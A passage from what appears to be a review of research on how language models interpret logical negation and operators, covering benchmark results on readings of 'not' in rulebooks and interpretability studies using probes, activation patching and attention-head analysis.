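| Odd loop | No | Yes | Cannot be determined |

The controls are rulebooks of the same size without loops. All four readings of "not" give the same answers on them, so a model can answer correctly without choosing among the readings. If a model does well on the controls and badly on the rulebooks with loops, size alone can't explain the difference.

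The next table gives accuracy in percent when the reading is named. The last row, calculated from the table above, is the score a model would get if it ignored the rulebook and always answered "yes" for the two stable-model readings and "cannot be determined" for the other two.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
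| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| One fixed answer per reading | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The three open models' twelve scores are all below the last row, so they are no evidence that these models can follow a named reading. The two perfect scores are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can, at least on these four kinds of rulebook. Both models gave different answers for the same sentences when only the named reading changed.

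DeepSeek-R1 got 81% of the controls right and Llama 78%, but both scored between 30% and 52% on each kind of loop. They may have understood the rules but used the wrong reading of "not". They may also have followed the chain of rules to "yes" without noticing the loop, an approach that gives the right answer on every control. Qwen's errors need another explanation, since it scored only 65% on the controls, where the choice of reading makes no difference.

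### Checking the reasoning behind the answers

A model that overlooks an odd loop and answers yes is right under the skeptical reading. Bao and colleagues therefore checked whether the written reasoning mentioned that there was no stable model. Llama answered 25 of the 30 skeptical odd-loop problems correctly but never mentioned this. Qwen answered 23 correctly and mentioned it once. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the proper reason all 30 times. Under the credulous reading, where the same oversight gives a wrong answer, Llama got two of the odd-loop rulebooks right and Qwen got three.

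In a broader check, a program extracted the truth values each model wrote for the query and for the statement connecting the loop to the rest of the proof, then compared them with the solvers' results. Among the correct answers it could check, the reasoning contradicted the solvers' results in 14% of cases for Qwen, 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for Llama. It found no contradictions in 724 correct answers from the three frontier models. However, the program relied on matching phrases and could check only about half of these models' correct answers, so the reasoning in the rest may contain errors.

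The check also showed where o4-mini went wrong under the well-founded reading. In one solution, it correctly found that the statements in the loop were undefined, but then treated the next statement as false because its only rule could not be applied, which made everything further along the chain false too. On the same rulebooks, o4-mini scored 100% under the procedural reading, which has the same correct answers, so its difficulty was evidently in carrying a third truth value through a proof.

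DeepSeek-R1 had a different problem. When a query was undefined, it concluded so in about 80% of its solutions, but in only 26% did it then give "undefined" as the chosen option. In some solutions it reversed its conclusion, and in others it used wording that the scoring program misread. Its score of 31% therefore understates how well it reasoned.

### The reading that models use by default

When the prompt named no reading and asked for common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 rulebooks. They answered yes on the controls and on even loops where the query follows from either side, and "cannot be determined" on the other two kinds. These answers amount to accepting a statement if the loop has at least one consistent resolution and the statement is true in every consistent resolution, a rule that matches none of the four readings.

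That is a sensible policy, similar to proof by cases. But each model gave the same answer to every rulebook of a given kind, so the 120 agreements show agreement on only four kinds of problem. The models may also have reached their answers differently. In the printed examples, Claude worked through both ways of resolving an even loop, while GPT-5.6 Sol assumed one statement in the loop was false and continued from there.

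The open models had no consistent default reading of "not". When the prompt named a reading, between 47% and 69% of their wrong answers matched the answers they gave when it didn't. This is weak evidence that they were defaulting to a preferred reading, because each problem has only two possible wrong answers.

### Reordering the rules

The order of the rules does not affect the correct answers in NAF-Bench. To test whether it affects the models' answers, Bao and colleagues presented each of 160 combinations of rulebook and instruction with the rules in four different orders. Qwen changed its answer at least once in 54% of the combinations, Llama in 64% and DeepSeek-R1 in 67%. The rate was 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

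The open models ran at temperature 0, which removes most randomness, so chance is unlikely to explain their changed answers. A model that used the same definition of "not" throughout could still lose track of related rules that were far apart. The models also changed their answers when the researchers presented the same logic in different vocabulary, as a story about escalations, sensor alarms or audits. Qwen and Llama each did so in 41% of groups and DeepSeek-R1 in 23%.

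### Larger and harder rulebooks

A program generated all the rulebooks in the main test, with the same depth and width and at most one loop in each. A model that knows some logic programming could therefore get full marks by checking for a loop and recognising its kind. This method might not work if several loops interacted.

Bao and colleagues varied the size of the rulebooks only for the open models. On 74 rulebooks of different depths and widths, accuracy did not consistently fall as size increased. Between the smallest and largest depths, Qwen fell from 71% to 64%, while Llama rose from 44% to 51%. A further set, with depths of up to 16, gave the same result. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the reading of "not" rather than from size. The evidence is limited, because models that do badly on small problems have little room to get worse on large ones.

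Bao and colleagues also released a harder set of 77 rulebooks, some of which require a search through the 256 possible combinations of truth values for eight variables. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that was not in the main test, scored 100% under the procedural reading, 98.7% under the well-founded one, 85.7% under the credulous one and 77.9% under the skeptical one. So at least one open model can follow a named reading well. They report no results for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on this set. Gemma's lower scores under the credulous and skeptical readings, which use stable models, may come from the search rather than from a misunderstanding of "not". *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested models on stable-model problems under one fixed reading and found that performance depended heavily on the number of stable models.

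### What a solver or more training adds

The researchers tried to improve the open models' use of the well-founded reading on a separate set of 44 rulebooks. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

| Model | Direct answer | Prompt to work out every truth value first | Translation for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 59 | 82 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45 | 57 | 77 |
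| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 48 | 70 |

The solver raised accuracy by 22 to 36 points, so the models could often read the rules correctly but not work out their consequences under the required meaning of "not". The longer prompt helped two of the models, but it also explained how undefined values spread through a proof, so the gain isn't due only to the models working more carefully.

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on worked solutions that a solver had checked raised its accuracy on new problems told as stories from 41% to 91%. On the same problems in abstract wording, the fine-tuned model got 28 of 44 right, compared with 30 before fine-tuning. It had learned to handle the story problems without learning a meaning of "not" that carried over to the abstract ones.

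### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negated question can greatly affect accuracy too. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and others began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The researchers counted the same answer as right for both versions. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

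A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the model can't have been guessing. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that Anna is smart?" often means "Anna is smart, isn't she?", and someone who agrees would answer yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. If they had scored the questions by the everyday reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than with the prefix. Its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%, which also fits that reading.

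The drop caused by "not" varied with the wording of the question. Models averaged 56.5% on questions such as "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?", about the same as on questions with "false" or "incorrect". They did worst on questions with "Does it not follow that", at 29.2%. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so the scores reflect the models' immediate interpretation of each question.

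## Measurements and interventions inside the model

A model's answers can show which meaning of "not" it follows, but not how it arrives at those answers. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues expected that researchers would have to analyze the algorithm a model runs to find out whether it has internal rules. The two main methods for this are trying to read a property from the model's activations, and changing the activations to see whether the answer changes.

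### Reading truth values from activations

To train an activation probe, researchers record a model's activations at one layer for many examples and fit a small classifier to them without changing the model's parameters. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The researchers trained one probe per layer on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B to predict with 94% accuracy whether a statement was true.

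Even if the probe scores highly, it may be doing part of the reasoning itself. Suppose one activation is 1 if the rulebook establishes that Anna is tall, another is 1 if it establishes that she is kind, and each is otherwise 0. A probe for "Anna is tall and kind" can add the two numbers and test whether the sum is above 1.5. It would be right every time, even if the model never combined the two facts. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe would compute "or".

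A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested three chatbot-style models on questions about the direction of cause and effect. Probes read the correct direction from the activations with at least 94% accuracy, but the models often gave confident wrong answers when they had to reply yes or no. When they chose between options A and B instead, they were right almost every time.

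Control tasks measure how much of a probe's score is due to the probe itself. Researchers replace the real labels with arbitrary ones that the model cannot have learned. If the probe predicts these equally well, its score on the real labels gives little information about the model.

Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, used two controls of this kind, one with shuffled labels and one with random numbers in place of activations. They trained probes for BERT and OpenLLaMA on sentences such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and "German Shepherd is a Carnivore", then tested them on combinations such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is Carnivorous". On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.65 for BERT and 0.74 for OpenLLaMA, and the controls scored 0. Other results were much closer to their controls. For implications between situations,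 such as "a hostile encounter involves emotions", the probes scored 0.96 and the controls between 0.89 and 0.94.

The probe judged the name, the breed and the diet with separate classifiers and joined their results with a fixed formula, so even the good scores are not evidence that the models represent "and". The researchers also looked for signs of step-by-step deduction. If a model inferred an implied situation from a stated one, the implied one should become readable in a later layer, but both were most readable in the same layers. Manigrasso and colleagues add that a successful probe doesn't prove reasoning, because the model might be recalling a stored association.

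A control designed for rulebooks could test whether the probe, rather than the model, is computing the "and". Researchers would train one probe to detect "tall and kind", which a rule requires, and another to detect "tall and loud", which no rule mentions. Equal scores would suggest that the probes were combining the facts themselves.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied multi-step deduction with the two SimpleLogic samplers, RP and LP. They trained small transformers on RP problems and on near-identical pairs of problems with opposite answers. These pairs cut the correlation between the number of rules and the correct answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also trained the models to write out proofs, which raised the accuracy of the models' immediate answers on LP by an average of 19 points. With enough layers, the models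 were almost as accurate when answering immediately as when writing out the steps, except on chains longer than any in training.

As Vompa and Tammet added layers, it also became easier to read from the activations whether an intermediate statement was provable. A model doing forward chaining would need this information, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses it.

### Copying activations between runs

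Activation patching is an intervention that copies activations from one problem into another. It takes three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. The first two process two slightly different prompts, and the third repeats one of them with an activation from the other. Here is a problem with two rules:

- A or B implies C.
- D implies E.
- A is true. B is false. D is true.
- What is the truth value of C?

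The shortest proof begins with the fact that settles the question, "A is true". If the question were about E, the proof would begin with "D is true". The researchers run the model on both versions of the question and save the activations. They then run the model on the first version again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved output from the second. If the model now ranks D above A, that component carries information about which conclusion the question concerns. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or others may compensate for it.

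The effect can be measured by how far the model's preference moves:

effect = (patched − original) / (other − original)

Each term is the model's score for D minus its score for A. If this difference is −4 in the original run, 4 in the other run and −1 after patching, the effect is 3/8, or about 0.38. An effect of 0 means that the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means that it changed the difference as much as changing the question did.

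Patching can only detect information that differs between the two versions. Both versions here contain the same "or", so the experiment can find heads that respond to the question but not heads that represent the operator.

### How models find the right rule

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, used problems like this one to study Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Each prompt began with a few solved examples, and the model had to write a short proof and then the answer. If a rule's condition was not satisfied, the right answer was "undetermined". On problems with "or", Mistral got about 70% right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B, which also had to solve problems with "and", got 86%. When a model failed on an "or" problem, the first word of its proof was wrong, for example B instead of A. The researchers therefore analyzed how the models choose that word.

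In Gemma-2-9B, they found 13 important attention heads, out of 672, which fall into four families. The table describes a typical head from each.

| Family | Apparent role | Where the head directs its attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | Find the rule that the question is about | Over 85% to that rule's conclusion |
| Mover heads | Carry this information to the place where the answer starts | About 50% to the letter in the question |
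| Fact-processing heads | Find the relevant fact | About 60% to the right fact |
| Decision heads | Select the letter to write | About 80% to the right letter |

Mistral has similar families of heads. The researchers checked these roles with further patches, for example by swapping the order of the two rules. The swap leaves the answer unchanged but should cause a head that finds a rule by its position to locate the wrong one. The rule-locating heads' activations had the largest effect.

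Patching heads one at a time tests whether each is necessary. To test whether the 13 heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues let only these run normally and fixed the outputs of all other heads to their values from the version with the other question. In the next table, 1 means the model favored the right letter as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it favored the other version's letter just as strongly.

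| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

All four families are needed, and together they restore nearly all of the normal preference. But the two versions are identical up to the letter in the question, and these models read from left to right, so fixing the other heads left intact everything they had computed from the rules and facts. The feed-forward networks also ran freely. The result therefore shows that a few heads are enough to tell the two questions apart, but not that 13 heads perform the whole deduction.

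The results also don't show that the two smaller models represent "or", because Hong and colleagues studied them only on problems with that operator. A model could start the proof in the example without reading the word "or", by finding the queried rule and naming the true fact in it. If the rule used "and" instead, the proof would have to start with "B is false", because the false fact keeps the rule from applying.

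The models used the facts. When the researchers switched which of A and B was true, patching one group of fact-processing heads in Mistral had an effect of 0.34.

### Small models trained only on deduction

Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on these problems. The smallest one to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three attention heads each, and its steps were much less separate than those of the large models. When the question was about the rule with one condition, the correct letter could already be read out after the second layer, and the third layer only passed it on. When the question was about the rule with "and" or "or", the first two layers produced a partial answer, which the third corrected.

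A single direction in the second layer's output determined which of these two procedures the third layer followed. When the researchers subtracted this direction on questions about the rule with one condition, the model consistently gave the first letter of a correct proof for the other rule. So a network can solve every problem without using a separate component for each task, and failing to find one for "and" would not show that a model misuses the word.

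Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, analyzed an even simpler task in more detail. Each problem has five rules with one condition each, such as "A implies B", and the model must decide whether one letter leads to another. The problems don't use "and", "or" or "not". A model with two layers and one attention head per layer learned the task from 3,072 examples with written-out steps and solved almost all new problems.

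Once the model has written "A", its second-layer head finds the rule that starts with A and copies that rule's conclusion, B. It then finds a rule that starts with B and continues from there. At the end, the model checks whether the target letter is among the conclusions it has written. On average, the head directed more than 99% of its attention to the expected place when it completed a rule or moved to the next one. The model had therefore learned a general way to follow rules, at least for this format.

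Without written-out steps, even a six-layer model only memorised its 150,000 training examples and did no better than guessing on new problems. In an earlier version of the data, a small model succeeded without steps, but it had no heads of this kind. Further tests showed that its accuracy came from counting the different letters in each problem, not from deduction, which worked because problems with a broken chain contained one more letter.

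### Facts, expressions and questions in different layers

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers more logic than Hong and colleagues' work. Its benchmark, PropLogic-MI, has one- and two-step problems covering 11 types of rule, including De Morgan's laws. One problem states that A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", and the model must immediately say whether C is true. The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

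The first experiment replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, which removes most of the information specific to that part. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order was the same in all four models. It also stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text.

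For the patching experiments, Chen and colleagues changed one fact so that the right answer flipped. In the example, making B true makes C false. They then copied activations from the original version into the changed one. This had the most effect at the truth value in a fact, the end of the expression and the end of the question. On harder problems, the truth values in the facts kept more of their influence in late layers.

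The researchers then looked for attention heads that might carry out this process and disabled them. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 heads that look up facts reduced the right answer's lead in probability by 0.74, on a scale where certainty is 1. Disabling 64 heads outside the identified groups changed it by only 0.04. The results were less clear for the other model families. Mistral's accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers disabled randomly chosen heads, and in Llama, disabling different kinds of head had much the same effect.

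The patching experiments used only problems that the model had answered correctly in both versions. When the facts came first, these made up about 76% of the problems for the Qwen models, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random answers would be right in both versions 25% of the time, so the samples for Llama and Mistral may contain many lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues state that their conclusions cover only successful reasoning.

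Patching the operator words had almost no effect, but this is very weak evidence that the models ignore them. The researchers changed only the facts, not the operators, so a patch copied an activation for "or" into a problem that had "or" in the same place. When the expression came before the changed fact, the two activations were identical because the model had not yet processed that fact.

### "Not" in factual questions

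Two studies changed "not" itself, although they used factual questions instead of rulebooks. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence in each pair contained "not", as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other was the same sentence without "not". Each pair had two possible answers, one right for each sentence. The table gives the results in percent.

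| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity to "not" | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding "not" moves the model's preference towards the answer that "not" makes correct. If "frog" is 5 points ahead of "mammal" without "not" and 1 point ahead with it, the model is sensitive to "not" but still wrongly answers "frog". High sensitivity therefore shows that "not" usually shifts the preference in the right direction, but the shift may be too small to change the answer.

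Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in later layers promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". They tested this by disabling attention at the end of the prompt from a chosen layer onwards, which stopped these layers from bringing in information from most of the text. Accuracy with "not" rose by 8 to 21 points, which is good evidence that late attention causes some of the errors. The gains may be slightly too high because they chose the best layer for each model using the same questions on which they measured accuracy. Between 31% and 36% of the answers were still wrong, so late attention is not the only cause of errors.

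Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might get such a sentence right. In construction, the model represents the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". In suppression, it makes words related to the negated concept less likely. They examined which words the attention outputs in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B promoted or suppressed, and used another language model to judge whether these words were relevant. They found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%, and concluded that models do both but rely more on construction. The comparison may favour construction, because many more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia".

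Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, emphasized suppression more. They asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the same question without "not", it repeated that answer (here, "Madrid") in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher.

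In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation shifted the activations at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for very different questions. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this shift, which they call a negation signal, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. According to their analysis, the signal weakens the original answer while other components promote a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris".

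The two accounts may differ because their questions leave different numbers of possible answers. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar alternatives, solid and liquid, which a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves countless answers, so the model has to pick one.

Neither process is quite what applying a rulebook requires. To apply "if Anna is not green, she is blue", a model only has to check whether "not green" holds, without producing another colour. A shared signal for "not" might be part of a general operator, but these questions do not test whether the same signal works in front of a group such as "tall or kind". The small transformers of Langedijk and colleagues failed when "not" came before such a group and they had not been trained on that combination.

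### Swapping "and" and "or"

The most direct way to look for an operator inside a model is to change only that operator and patch the resulting activations. Hong and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-27B. They always asked about the rule with two conditions, one true and the other false. If A is true and B is false, replacing "A or B implies C" with "A and B implies C" changes the first letter of the proof from A to B.

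Many of the heads that affected this choice were mover and decision heads. Two others, in layer 23, attended to the word "and" or "or" as well as to the queried rule, and had the strongest direct effect on the decision heads. They did not show this pattern when the question concerned the rule with one condition. Hong and colleagues call them logical-operator heads, and report that such heads do not seem to exist or to matter much in Gemma-2-9B. They also caution that limited computing power made their analysis of the larger model less thorough.

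This is the best evidence so far that a large model has components that respond to the operator. However, the swap changes both the operator and the answer, so a head that carried only the letter B would also have an effect. The two heads in layer 23 attend to the operator word, which makes this less likely for them but does not show what information they pass on. *PragWorld* (2025), which edits "and" and "or" in conversations and patches the resulting activations, has the same limitation because it uses only cases in which the edit changes the model's answer.

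Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, solved a similar problem for if-then rules. They gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and a second version with the two animals swapped. Having both versions let them patch from a problem where the condition is true but the answer is "cat", or from one where the condition is false but the answer is "dog". In layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, the answer after patching depended on whether the condition was true in the source problem. From layer 23 onwards, it matched the source problem's animal. In 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, the results met the researchers' criterion for a separate representation of the condition.

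The same design would work for operators. Suppose the original problem is "A or B implies C", where A is true and B is false, so the proof starts with A. The table shows which letter the model should choose after a patch from each of three other problems.

| Source of the patch | First letter in the source problem | Letter if the patch carries the operator | Letter if the patch carries the answer |
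|---|---|---|---|
| "And", A true, B false | B | B | B |
| "Or", A false, B true | B | A | B |
| "And", A false, B true | A | B | A |

Hong and colleagues' swap corresponds to the first row, where both explanations predict B. The other two rows would separate them.

Researchers would also have to test whether the patch works in other problems. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a method to find a direction in the activations that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat". It worked almost perfectly for that pair but had practically no effect on a new pair of words. A direction that turns "or" into "and" could fail in the same way, so researchers should try it on new letters, on ordinary sentences and on rules with different conditions. If it represents the operator's meaning, it should change whether a rule applies only when exactly one of the rule's two conditions holds, not when both or neither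 do.
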